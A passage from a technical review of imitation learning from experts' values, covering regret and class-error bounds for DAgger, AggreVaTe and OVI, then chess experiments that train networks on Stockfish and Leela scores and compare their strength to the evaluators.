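The class error, ε_class, reflects the limits of the student's model class. For the policy in the class that does best on all the situations collected, it is the average amount by which the cost-to-go of the policy's action exceeds the lowest cost-to-go of any available action. More rounds of training will not remove this error if the class is too simple. The factor T converts the average per decision into a total for the run.

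The regret, ε_regret, is the average amount by which the successive students did worse than the best single policy chosen in hindsight. It arises because each student has to act before anyone knows which situations it will reach. The theorem's limiting result assumes a "no-regret" training method, for which this amount shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. Such a method is not always available. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) constructs a task on which the average regret does not approach zero if the learner can use only policies from its original class, whether the expert provides actions or values. The paper avoids the problem by letting the learner use mixtures of those policies.

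The last term accounts for any decisions the expert made while the developer was collecting data. Q_max is the largest possible cost-to-go, and α describes how quickly the expert's share of the decisions declines. This term also goes to zero as N grows, leaving a limit of J(expert) + Tε_class.

Under this definition ε_class can't be negative, because no action has a lower cost than the best one. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, compare the student's action with the expert's, and that difference can be negative. Suppose a driver always turns left at a junction and finishes the trip at a cost of 10, although turning right and then driving as usual would cost 8. A student that learns from these costs will turn right, and the error at that junction is −2. If the average over all situations is also negative, the guaranteed upper bound on the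 student's cost falls below the expert's cost, so the student must eventually beat the expert. Ross and Bagnell's proof contains this tighter comparison, but they loosen it in the final step.

DAgger's guarantee can't show that a student surpasses its expert, because DAgger minimises disagreement with the expert, which can't fall below zero. AggreVaTe can identify an action that is better than the expert's usual one, but only on the assumption that the expert chooses every action after it. Experiments are needed to show how often real students surpass their experts in this way.

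The guarantee covers the best student in the sequence, and later students can be much worse. Cheng and Boots give an example in which a student must use the same number, x, for two successive actions. The first action takes it to position 10x, and the cost is the squared distance between that position and the second action, or 81x². The best choice is x = 0. If the first student uses x = 1, it reaches position 10, where the best second action is 10, so the next student uses x = 10 and reaches position 100. Training on both positions gives x = 55, and the next round gives x = 220, which raises the cost from the original 81 to about 3.9 million. If the multiplier were below 1, the students would converge on zero.

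Developers often keep the last student anyway, and Cheng and Boots mention reports that it performs well. They show that regularisation, which discourages large changes in the policy, can make keeping the last student safer.

### When the expert's values mislead

Even perfectly accurate values can mislead a student, as in Ross and Bagnell's example of a narrow cliff road and a longer, safer one. They give no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the student drives the safe road as well as the expert but crashes half the time on the narrow road. If the total cost of taking the narrow road is 10 without a crash and 100 with one, the student's expected cost there is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55.

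| | Cost if the expert drives | Cost if the student drives |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow road | 10 | 55 |
| Safe road | 15 | 15 |

At the fork, AggreVaTe records the expert's costs of 10 and 15 and trains the student to take the narrow road. The student then incurs a cost of 55, when it could have incurred 15. Collecting more data would not help, because both recorded costs are correct. They are the costs of the expert driving after the fork, but the student will be driving.

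The guarantee still holds in this example, but it is weak. Measured by the expert's values, the student loses nothing at the fork. All 45 points of its extra cost come from the narrow road, where no policy in its class can steer well enough, so ε_class is large.

Training never penalises the choice that led to those crashes, because in each round AggreVaTe compares candidate policies on a fixed collection of situations that earlier students reached. The situations on the narrow road count equally against a candidate whichever way it would turn at the fork. At the fork itself, the narrow road always looks 5 points better.

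Ross and Bagnell also describe a method that reverses the roles. The expert can supply the situations, and the student tries an action and finishes the run by itself. The costs recorded at the fork would now be 55 and 15, and the student would learn to take the safe road. However, somebody has to run the student and measure what happens, because an expert's scores can't replace those measurements. The student will also get no practice on the safe road if all the situations come from an expert who never uses it.

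### When copying actions is enough

The T²ε bound makes behavioural cloning look hopeless for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it can do much better if realizability holds, meaning here that the student's class contains the expert's policy. They analysed cloning with the usual logarithmic loss. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

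J(expert) − J(student) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J now stands for reward, so higher is better. R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and n is the number of recorded runs. With R = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, about 1,530 runs guarantee that the student is within 0.1 of the expert. The length of the runs does not appear in the formula, so the same number is enough whether each run has 10 steps or 10,000.

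The proof deals with whole runs. The student and the expert pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. After a disagreement, the student can lose at most R. The older bound starts from an average error rate per step, so it has to cover the case where errors are spread so evenly that nearly every run contains one. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance that a run contains any error.

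If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R grows with T, and the student's shortfall can grow in proportion to T instead of T². They also proved that no interactive method can improve on this for every class of policies, even when mistakes are easy to correct. Interaction can still help with particular classes. For example, if the student has to learn a separate policy for each step, the class grows with T, so the shortfall grows with T² again, and DAgger can reduce it.

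In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave each student the same network design as its expert, so the student could in principle match it. Longer runs did not noticeably widen the gap between student and expert in a simulated walking task or in the Atari game Beamrider. The gap did widen in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings required a more complex expert.

The kart experiment is consistent with these results. Realizability probably failed there, because a weighted sum of pixel colours almost certainly can't reproduce a human driver's actions. Without realizability, the length of the task can again multiply the error of the best available policy.

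To examine when values help, Foster and colleagues also constructed two-step tasks in which the expert acts at random according to a complicated rule, but its values make good actions easy to choose. When the student received values for the situations it reached itself, it could match the expert using AggreVaTe after a number of runs that did not depend on the rule's complexity. The number of runs needed grew with that complexity if the values came only with recorded runs, or if the student could ask about its own situations but received only actions.

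They call a similar construction "somewhat contrived", and the negative results apply to students that must choose a policy from a fixed class. Still, the student needs both the values and the interaction in these tasks. For a developer with access to an evaluator, where the student collects scores can matter as much as how many it collects.

### When values don't help

In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) gave the student more access by letting it ask for the expert's value of any action in any situation. If the expert's policy belongs to the student's class, AggreVaTe needs a number of runs proportional to T² log(|Π|/δ)/ε², where ε is now the acceptable shortfall. The number of value queries is the number of runs multiplied by the number of actions. If the expert lies outside the class, the student may need exponentially many queries, even when some policy in the class performs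 as well as the expert.

Li's proof sketch uses a task that resembles a building with a huge number of doors. A series of left-or-right choices leads to one of them. One special door offers a reward of 1 for the right final choice. Every other door opens onto a randomly chosen room, where one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The correct action for each room is arbitrary, so there is no pattern to learn.

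The expert knows the whole list, so it can earn 1 through any door. Every left or right turn therefore has a value of exactly 1, and asking for those values reveals nothing. The student's class contains only fixed sequences of turns. One of these leads through the special door and earns 1 every time, but the student has to find it by checking doors one at a time or learn the list of rooms. With 30 binary choices, there are more than a billion sequences.

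This is an extreme case of the problem of the two roads. All the routes are equally good for an expert that can handle whatever follows, so the student can't tell from the expert's values which route suits it.

### Inferring values from actions

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that seems to conflict with Li's. Its algorithm, OVI, can match an expert whose policy the student can't represent, without access to the expert's values. OVI queries the expert only for the action the expert would take in situations the student reaches. It requires a class of candidate value functions that includes the expert's.

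OVI trains the student for one step of the task at a time. It runs the student up to that step and collects the expert's actions there. It then finds the candidate value function under which the expert's actions look best compared with the student's, shifts the student towards actions that this function rates highly, and repeats. If no candidate gives the expert a clear advantage, then the expert's true value function doesn't either, and the student must perform almost as well as the expert.

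For example, suppose there are three actions, and the true function gives left and middle a value of 1 and right a value of 0. The only other candidate function gives right a value of 1 and the others 0. The expert chooses between left and middle by some complicated rule, and the student begins by choosing all three equally often. Under the true function, the expert scores 1 and the student scores 2/3. Under the other, they score 0 and 1/3. OVI therefore selects the true function and moves the student away from right. Once the student stops choosing right, it scores the same as the expert under both functions, even though it hasn't learned the expert's rule.

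OVI and Li's result are compatible because the student in Li's theorem doesn't start with a small class of candidate value functions. The number of expert queries in the main theorem grows with log|Q|, where |Q| is the number of candidates. In Li's building, the value function depends on the list of correct actions, so a class that covers every possibility must include a function for every list. With about a billion rooms, log|Q| is more than 700 million, and OVI's guarantee is useless.

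OVI also avoids the limits that Foster and colleagues found for students that receive only actions. Those students started without candidate value functions and had to return a policy from a fixed class, whereas OVI can return policies it builds from its candidates.

Viano and colleagues summarise what is possible in general for tasks with more than one step. In the table, "yes" means that the amount of data needed grows only moderately with the length of the task and the logarithm of the class's size.

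| What the student can represent | Learning from recorded runs | Asking for the expert's actions in its own situations |
|---|---|---|
| The immediate reward of each action | No | No |
| The expert's values | No | Yes, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with behavioural cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

Immediate rewards are not enough because they don't show which early actions lead to rewarding situations later. Values fail with recorded runs because they don't distinguish between actions that are equally good for the expert. Suppose the expert always takes the same one of two such actions. A student that relies on values alone may take the other, which leads to a situation that no recording covers. Viano and colleagues proved that, for some tasks, such students fail even with unlimited recordings. The problem disappears if the student can ask the expert what to do after the unfamiliar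 action.

However, OVI's guarantee requires many expert queries. Their number grows with the fifth power of the task's length and with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable shortfall, so halving ε multiplies the queries by 16. A variant called OVI+ reduces that factor to 4, but the student still has to perform the task as many times as with OVI.

Viano and colleagues also compared the methods on four small control tasks. The experts were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the students had two hidden layers of 2 to 64 units each. Behavioural cloning and DAgger worked well with 64 units per layer but did worse as the students shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with 2 units per layer. These results fit the theory, but the experiments used a simplified version of OVI that the theorem does not cover, and network width is only a rough measure of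 what a student can represent.

In a separate artificial task, OVI reached the expert's level of reward much faster than DAgger. DAgger's behaviour gradually came to resemble the expert's, while OVI's stayed as different as it was at the start. Viano and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for distilling language models, where the student usually can't represent the teacher's policy.

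## Chess experiments with a known evaluator

Most of the proofs assume that the student can represent or closely approximate the function it has to learn. Nobody knows whether that holds for a neural network that learns from a chess engine, so researchers have to train one and measure the result. Chess suits such experiments because the evaluator, Stockfish, is free software that anyone can run. A researcher can have it evaluate any position, choose how long it searches, and then play the trained student against it.

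Stockfish searches through possible continuations and applies a small, fast neural network to the positions it reaches. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained much larger networks to predict Stockfish's scores without searching. A network that predicted these scores perfectly would play as well as Stockfish.

### Fifteen billion scores

The team downloaded 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds scoring each position and 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in it. This produced 15.3 billion action-values, about 29 per position. Scoring the moves alone would have taken a single machine 8,864 days, or more than 24 years. The best-move label for a position was the move with the highest action-value.

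After converting Stockfish's scores to win percentages, the team divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 points wide. The network was trained to predict which bin a score fell into. In the earlier example of a position with three legal moves, move A (62 per cent) falls into the 80th bin, B (60 per cent) into the 77th and C (5 per cent) into the 7th, so A and B still have different labels.

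An ordinary classifier would treat the 79th bin as just as wrong for move A as the 7th. To penalise near misses less, the team spread each label over the neighbouring bins in a narrow bell curve. In a smaller trial, this raised the share of chess puzzles the student solved from 80.6 to 82.0 per cent. The number of bins hardly mattered, as the share stayed between 83.0 and 84.4 per cent with anywhere from 16 to 256 bins.

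The students were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. Their input was a 77-character string listing the position's pieces, the side to move, castling rights and a few other details. Training used about 41 billion examples per student, so each action-value appeared two or three times.

Memorisation can't explain much of what the students learned. The test positions came from games played in a different month, and 14.7 per cent of them, mostly from the opening, also appeared in the training data. In the main set of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions did.

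### How each label becomes a move

| Label | What the network predicts | How the student chooses a move |
|---|---|---|
| State-value | The win chance of the side to move | Runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the worst one for the opponent |
| Action-value | The win chance after a given move | Runs the network on each legal move and picks the highest score |
| Best move | A probability for each of 1,968 possible moves | Runs the network once and picks the most probable legal move |

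For the two kinds of value, the network returns a probability for each bin, and the student averages the bin values, weighted by those probabilities. If the network gave a probability of one half each to bins at 60 and 64 per cent, the score would be 62 per cent.

A typical position has about 30 legal moves. A student that predicts values therefore runs its network about 30 times per turn, while a student that predicts the best move runs it once. This difference in computation makes the labels harder to compare.

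### Strength against the evaluator

Ruoss and his co-authors held a tournament among their action-value students, Stockfish and several other chess programs, with 400 games between each pair. The largest student was rated 2299 and the evaluator 2711. This 412-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 9 per cent for the student against the evaluator. The student solved 95.4 per cent of the 10,000 puzzles, which require a program to find the whole winning sequence, and the evaluator solved 99.8 per cent. The student took 57 milliseconds per move and the evaluator about 1.5 seconds.

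Larger students did better, but the gains shrank. The 9-million-parameter student was rated 2025, the 136-million one 2259 and the 270-million one 2299. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran the released networks in a new tournament and found nearly the same spacing. With the largest network's rating fixed at 2299, the smallest was rated 2044 and the middle one 2257.

The evaluator was weaker than Stockfish can be because it had to score every legal move for the same 50 milliseconds, so it spent most of its time on moves that a normal search would quickly abandon. Stockfish had a rating of 2935 when it could divide 1.5 seconds among the moves as its search required.

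Against human players on Lichess, the largest student had a blitz rating of 2895. This cannot be meaningfully compared with the evaluator's rating of 2711, because an Elo rating describes results against a particular pool of opponents, and the evaluator never played for a rating against humans. Against other programs on Lichess, the same student was rated 2299 and the evaluator 2713. The student's tournament rating is also 2299, but this does not confirm the Lichess result, because the team set the tournament scale by fixing the student at that number.

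Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons why the student's rating was almost 600 points higher against humans than against programs. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on and give the student a chance to spoil a won position. And programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. Chess masters who examined the games found that most of the student's losses to programs each came from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the student captured with a rook and judged its own position to be better, while Stockfish favored the student's opponent. One move later, the student's scores agreed with Stockfish's. The team did not measure how much each factor contributed.

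Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the description of the 2895 rating as grandmaster level goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings run well above those from games played in person, and nobody has tested these networks in games with long time limits. The rating is also based on only 174 games. The 412-point gap in the tournament better measures how much of the evaluator's strength the student acquired.

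### Scores against best moves

To compare the labels, the team trained three 9-million-parameter students, one on each kind of label, and had them play 200 games against each other. The ratings below are relative to the student trained on best moves.

| Label | Elo with the same number of games | Elo with the same number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Action-values | +492 | +252 |
| State-values | +257 | +264 |
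| Best moves | 0 | 0 |

When the students learned from the same number of games, the one that learned action-values was far ahead. But it also had more labels, because each position supplies about 29 action-values and only one state-value or best move. When every student received 40 million labels, its advantage over the state-value student disappeared. The two scored 252 and 264 Elo points, a difference within the margins of error of a little over 20 points. Both remained about 250 points ahead of the student that learned best moves, which means an expected score of about 81 per cent against it.

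In a related comparison on 1 million games, the best-move student chose the evaluator's top move almost as often as the state-value student did (56.7 per cent of test positions, against 58.5 per cent), but it solved far fewer of the puzzles (65.7 per cent, against 77.5 per cent). This suggests that when it disagreed with the evaluator, it tended to pick worse moves than the state-value student did, as one would expect, since its labels contained no information about how bad the other moves were.

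Best-move labels took much more of the evaluator's time than the same number of scores. To produce each best-move label, the team scored every legal move and kept only which one ranked first. Producing 40 million of these labels this way would take about 670 days of Stockfish's time, compared with about 23 days for 40 million scores of either kind. A developer could get best moves with less computation by letting Stockfish search normally, but the study did not test labels made that way.

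When a student must be trained on few positions but many queries are available, scoring every move (action-values) extracts more from each position than scoring the position alone (state-values). If positions are plentiful and queries are the main constraint, one score per position works just as well.

### Why scores did better

Ruoss and colleagues think the best-move student did worse because its labels contained less information. They suspect, but did not test, that training on the evaluator's full distribution over moves, instead of only its first choice, would largely close the gap.

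Some of the 250 points may instead come from extra computation during play, rather than from what the student learned from better labels. A value student examines every legal move before it plays, and the state-value student also evaluates the position that each move leads to. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of value student as searching one move deep.

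The Hex experiment by Anthony, Tian and Barber avoids this problem because both of its networks chose each move in a single run. The network trained on how the expert had divided its search among moves was about 50 Elo points stronger than the one trained on the expert's chosen move. If chess were similar, richer labels alone would explain only a small part of the gap, but the game and the expert were both different.

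Networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, offer a more direct test. They are trained to predict how often a search explored each move, which is the kind of full distribution Ruoss and his co-authors had in mind. They are also trained to predict the result of the game, so the same network can play either by picking the move with the highest predicted probability or by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best.

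| Network | Elo with one run per turn | Elo when checking every legal move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, transformer | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |
| Leela, convolutional | 2096 | 2168 | 72 |
| Leela, T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |

Monroe and colleagues measured the first two networks' ratings, with margins of error of 36 to 40 points. The other two ratings come from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, also trained its network on the results of a search.

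All four networks played better when they checked every move, even though they had learned from full distributions, so a full distribution probably would not close the whole gap. It is still unclear how much of the gap it would close, because these networks learned their values from game results and not from an evaluator's scores. Answering that would require training a student on Stockfish's scores for all the moves in a position, converted into probabilities, and letting it choose a move in a single run.

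Ye and colleagues also found a case in which best moves were better labels than state values. They trained transformers of about 7 million parameters on Stockfish 16 labels from at most 100,000 games. With 100,000 games, the student trained on best moves reached a rating of 1467, compared with 1078 for the student trained on state values. The student trained on action values reached 1521, but it had about 29 times as many labels as the others.

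The most likely reason for the conflict is the amount of data. These students had about 6.6 million best moves or state-values to learn from, compared with 40 million in the DeepMind comparison. To choose a move, a state-value student has to compare about 30 positions that differ by only one move, and several of them may have nearly the same true value. Small errors can then change its choice, and reducing them may take a lot of data. Neither study tested this explanation. Still, the 250-point advantage of scores was measured at one scale, and it may not carry over to a developer with much less data.

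### Longer thinking time

Ruoss et al. tested whether giving Stockfish more time to produce the labels would improve a student with 9 million parameters, trained on 1 million games. More time should help if the evaluator's accuracy limited the student.

| Stockfish's time per score | Puzzles solved | Agreement with the evaluator's top move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 84.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 seconds | 85.4% | 62.5% |
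| 0.2 seconds | 84.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 83.3% | 63.0% |

Giving the evaluator ten times as much time did not clearly improve the student. The student was small and probably could not reproduce even the quicker scores accurately enough for better ones to help. The team did not repeat the test with the 270-million-parameter student, which might have benefited more.

Puzzles are also an imperfect measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained one of Leela's networks further on puzzles alone, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points. A student trained on slower, more accurate scores could therefore have become somewhat stronger without solving more puzzles.

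The choice of positions made a much bigger difference. The team had removed duplicates, so the starting position and popular openings appeared in the training data no more often than any other position. When they sampled positions as often as they arise in real games, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3 to 49.9 per cent. Tesauro and Sejnowski had run into the same difficulty with positions from ordinary play in backgammon.

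The student's design mattered too. With the number of parameters held fixed, a network of 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent of the puzzles and one of 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent, but 32 layers gave no further gain. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a still larger student would match the evaluator or whether it would need a different design. The Leela transformer, which treats each square of the board as a separate unit, is some evidence that a different design would help. It has 191 million parameters and, running once per turn, had a rating of 2374, higher than that of the 270-million-parameter student that checked every move. However, it learned from a different expert and different games.

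### What the labels left out

Some of the students' failures had nothing to do with accuracy. They came from information that the labels or the inputs did not contain.

The labels did not record the distance to checkmate. In a game against a human, the 9-million-parameter student passed over a mate in three for a move that led to mate in five.

The bins cause the same problem in positions without a forced mate. The conversion formula puts every lead of more than about 13 pawns in the top bin, so the student's predictions don't distinguish an overwhelming advantage from an even larger one. The team let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the student's results on Lichess include a little help from its evaluator.

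The student's input also omits the history of the game. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the student receives only the current position and can't detect whether it has occurred before. The team added a rule that sets a move's win chance to 50 per cent if it would make a position occur for the third time. This stops the student from accidentally causing the draw on its next move, but the student still can't plan ahead to avoid one.

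Without such a rule, a student can draw many of its games. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a student on the best moves from the same dataset and let it play on Lichess. It drew 41 per cent of its fast "bullet" games, but only 5 per cent of its games in a tournament against Stockfish. They attribute the difference to repetition, which Stockfish can detect and avoid.

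The action-value student also did not learn which moves are legal, because Stockfish had scored only legal ones. When the DeepMind team let it choose from all 1,968 possible moves, its top choice was legal in 0.5 per cent of ordinary test positions. This did not harm its play, because a separate program always supplied the legal moves. But it shows that a student's scores can be meaningless for kinds of input the evaluator never scored, and that this cannot be detected from the scores alone.

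The best-move student did far better on this test. At least 99.5 per cent of its top choices were legal in ordinary test positions, openings and puzzles. Best-move labels give less information than scores do about how good the alternatives are, but more about which moves are legal, because the labelled move is always legal. Over hundreds of millions of examples, the student can learn the rules from these labels.

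### Unfamiliar positions

In Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, the pieces on each player's back row start in a shuffled order. The rules are otherwise almost the same, and Stockfish can play it by searching as usual. The 9-million-parameter student was rated 2054 against programs in ordinary chess and 1539 in Fischer random. The two ratings come from separate sets of games, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but that alone can't explain a difference of more than 500 points. Much of what the student had learned evidently depended on the usual starting position.

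Mészáros and colleagues studied this kind of failure more systematically. Their student had 270 million parameters and learned only from best moves. They removed every position from its training data in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions, which made up less than half a per cent of the data, can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They then let the student choose any of the 1,968 moves, legal or not, in positions it could not have seen in training.

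| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Fischer random starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Any shuffled starting position | 97.0% | 22.8% |
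| Two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The student usually made legal moves even in unusual positions, which it could not have done by merely memorising common ones. On boards with up to 15 knights, nine out of ten of its moves were legal. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king to attack. It made this mistake in four of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

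General-purpose language models did much worse in a comparable test. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) placed pieces on random squares and asked several models for a move. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 51.6 per cent of these positions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 72.0 per cent, compared with 0.2 and 2.2 per cent in well-known positions. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and neither had trained specifically on an evaluator's outputs. The random boards also differed from those Mészáros and her co-authors used. The contrast suggests that hundreds of millions of examples from one game can teach a model the rules more reliably than general training did, but it is weak evidence about newer models or models given time to reason.

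The quality of the student's moves is harder to judge from the table, because agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves the position has. A puzzle usually has one good move, so a strong student will often find the same move as Stockfish. At the start of a game, several moves are about equally good, so two strong players may well choose differently. With 15 knights against a lone king, White probably has many ways to win, so even 2 per cent agreement doesn't prove that the student's moves were bad.

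Mészáros and her co-authors tested the student in complete games by entering it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It scored 61 per cent in ordinary chess and 36 per cent in Fischer random. The Fischer random score was lower even though Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in each game, so the student never had to handle the unfamiliar opening itself.

On Lichess, by contrast, the student's ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and her co-authors suggest that humans also rely on remembered patterns and are weakened by the shuffled start, whereas Stockfish's search is unaffected. But the student's Lichess opponents had an average rating of 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Fischer random, where many more of them were human. The student faced the same opponents in both games in the tournament, which is therefore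 stronger evidence that it lost strength in Fischer random.

This student was also much weaker than DeepMind's to begin with. It trained on about a sixteenth as many examples and learned only from best moves, so its results don't show how well a student of the same size trained on action-values would play in strange positions.

The hardest test was Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. Against weakened versions of a Stockfish program adapted for such variants, the student finished last, with a score of 15 per cent. It won 76 of 500 games, 31 as White and, according to the paper's results table, 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black alone, which contradicts the table and the 15 per cent score.) About 96 per cent of its moves were legal. The student could apply the rules for moving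 pieces to a game it had never seen, but all its training labels came from an evaluator whose goal was checkmate, which is impossible for Black in Horde.

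## Cases in which the student surpassed its evaluator

The searchless chess student finished 412 Elo points below Stockfish, and even copying Stockfish's scores perfectly would only have let it match Stockfish. To surpass its evaluator, a student needs something the scores do not supply, which may come from searching through future moves, from rewards the task itself provides, or from knowledge it had before training on the scores.

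### Putting the student inside a search

Stockfish contains a student of this kind. Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a handwritten formula that combined chess concepts such as the placement and activity of the pieces. Its search looked ahead through possible continuations and applied the formula at the end of each line. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added an alternative, an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which Nasu had invented two years earlier for shogi, or Japanese chess.

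Stockfish searched millions of positions to a moderate depth, and the developers trained the network to predict the resulting scores from the positions alone. They then replaced the formula with the network, which evaluated the position at the end of each line in a new search.

Suppose the training scores come from searches 8 moves deep and the finished engine has time to search 20 moves deep. If the network's predictions were perfect, the engine would in effect search 28 moves deep. If each extra move doubles the work, the old engine would need 2⁸ = 256 times as long to search that deep. The network is only about twice as slow as the formula, so *Chess AI* (2021) describes it as a multiplier of search depth. Real predictions are imperfect, so the actual benefit is much smaller.

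The network is fast because a typical move changes few of its inputs. Each input records whether a particular piece stands on a particular square, given where a king is. When a knight moves, one input switches off and another switches on. The program can update the first layer's sums with a subtraction and an addition instead of recalculating them.

In 60,000 fast games, the version with NNUE was 92.8 Elo points (±2.1) stronger than the version with the handwritten formula, which means it scored about 63 per cent. In 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight processor threads, its advantage was 89.5 points. To win, the network only had to score positions more accurately than the formula it replaced, by enough to make up for its lower speed. The results therefore don't imply that it was more accurate than the searches it had learned from.

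### Stockfish as a student of Leela

Stockfish's developers later used a different evaluator, the rival engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela's much larger network learns from games the engine plays against itself. *The importance of open data* (Leela Chess Zero, June 2021) announced that Stockfish had adopted a network trained on Leela's data.

The measured gain was small. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) reports 3.6 Elo points in fast games and 2.7 in slower ones, with margins of error of 3.3 and 2.4. Stockfish 14, released soon afterwards, used billions of positions scored by Leela and billions scored by Stockfish. Against Stockfish 13, it won four times as many game pairs as it lost, where a pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed. But its network was also larger and differently designed, and its search had improved, so we can infer little from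 that result about the value of Leela's scores.

Leela's scores have since become standard training material. Stockfish 18 introduced a training system that can handle more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44, though these gains again come from all the changes in each release together.

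Stockfish usually beats Leela at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition among leading programs. It beat Leela in the Season 28 final in 2025 with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary*, 2025). Leela lost all six finals from Season 23 to Season 28, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 (Blass, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). In the Season 29 final, Stockfish beat another engine, Reckless (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

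Leela does better in other tests. In Schröder's *Leela the forgotten engine*, it scored 55.8 per cent over 3,000 games against Stockfish 17.1. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics processors, and there is no neutral way to decide how much of each makes a fair match. The student is therefore stronger than its evaluator under TCEC's conditions, but not under all others.

That is still notable, because Leela also uses search in these matches. Stockfish compensates for its simpler network with speed. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* gives speeds of about 50 million positions a second for Stockfish with NNUE and 40,000 for Leela, a ratio of 1,250 to 1.

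A more accurate evaluator can be a handicap if it is slower. In August 2026 Stockfish's developers adopted a network that evaluated positions better than the previous one but ran more slowly. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) shows that the new network failed a test that required it to be no weaker than the old one at fast time limits. It passed when the limit was set in positions instead of seconds, and it was slightly stronger in very long games.

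### A student that could not catch up

Search doesn't help a student surpass its evaluator if the evaluator can search just as well. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.32 million parameters by self-play and then a student with 13.4 times fewer parameters. The student learned from 20 million stored positions, which recorded the share of a search given to each move and how the game ended. Both networks then played with the same kind of search.

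| Searches per move | Teacher's Elo | Student's Elo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 | 417 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 | 378 |

Ten times as much search raised the student's rating by 176 points but left it 241 points below the teacher's rating at the lower search setting. The teacher reached 2,925 with only 1,000 searches per move, about the same rating as the student with 100,000.

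A smaller network runs faster, so a comparison with equal numbers of searches may be unfair to it. Braun checked this with an earlier student, 13.2 times smaller than its own teacher. The student trailed by 291 points when each network had 64 searches. In the time the teacher took for 64 searches, the student could do 186, and it still trailed by 166 points. It matched the teacher at 850 searches, which would be a fair allowance if only the network's arithmetic took time. But managing the search also takes time, and that work doesn't shrink with the network.

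The student was thus about 3 times as fast as its evaluator, whereas Stockfish was 1,250 times as fast as Leela. This probably explains much of the difference between the two cases, but it may not explain all of it, because Stockfish and Leela also run on different hardware and search in different ways, and Stockfish's network learned from far more positions.

### Rewards from the task

According to proofs about AggreVaTe, a student can outperform an expert whose usual actions are not the best available. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) tested this with neural networks. In its version, AggreVaTeD, the student performs the task, receives the expert's cost-to-go for its actions, and shifts its policy slightly towards those with a lower cost-to-go. AggreVaTe instead stores the data from every round and retrains on all of it.

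| Task | Student's performance relative to the expert's |
|---|---|
| Cart-pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 25% better |
| Acrobot: swing up a two-part arm | 5.8% better |
| Walker: walk on two simulated legs | 5.4% better |
| Hopper: hop on one simulated leg | 3% worse |
| Parse handwritten algebra | 3% worse |

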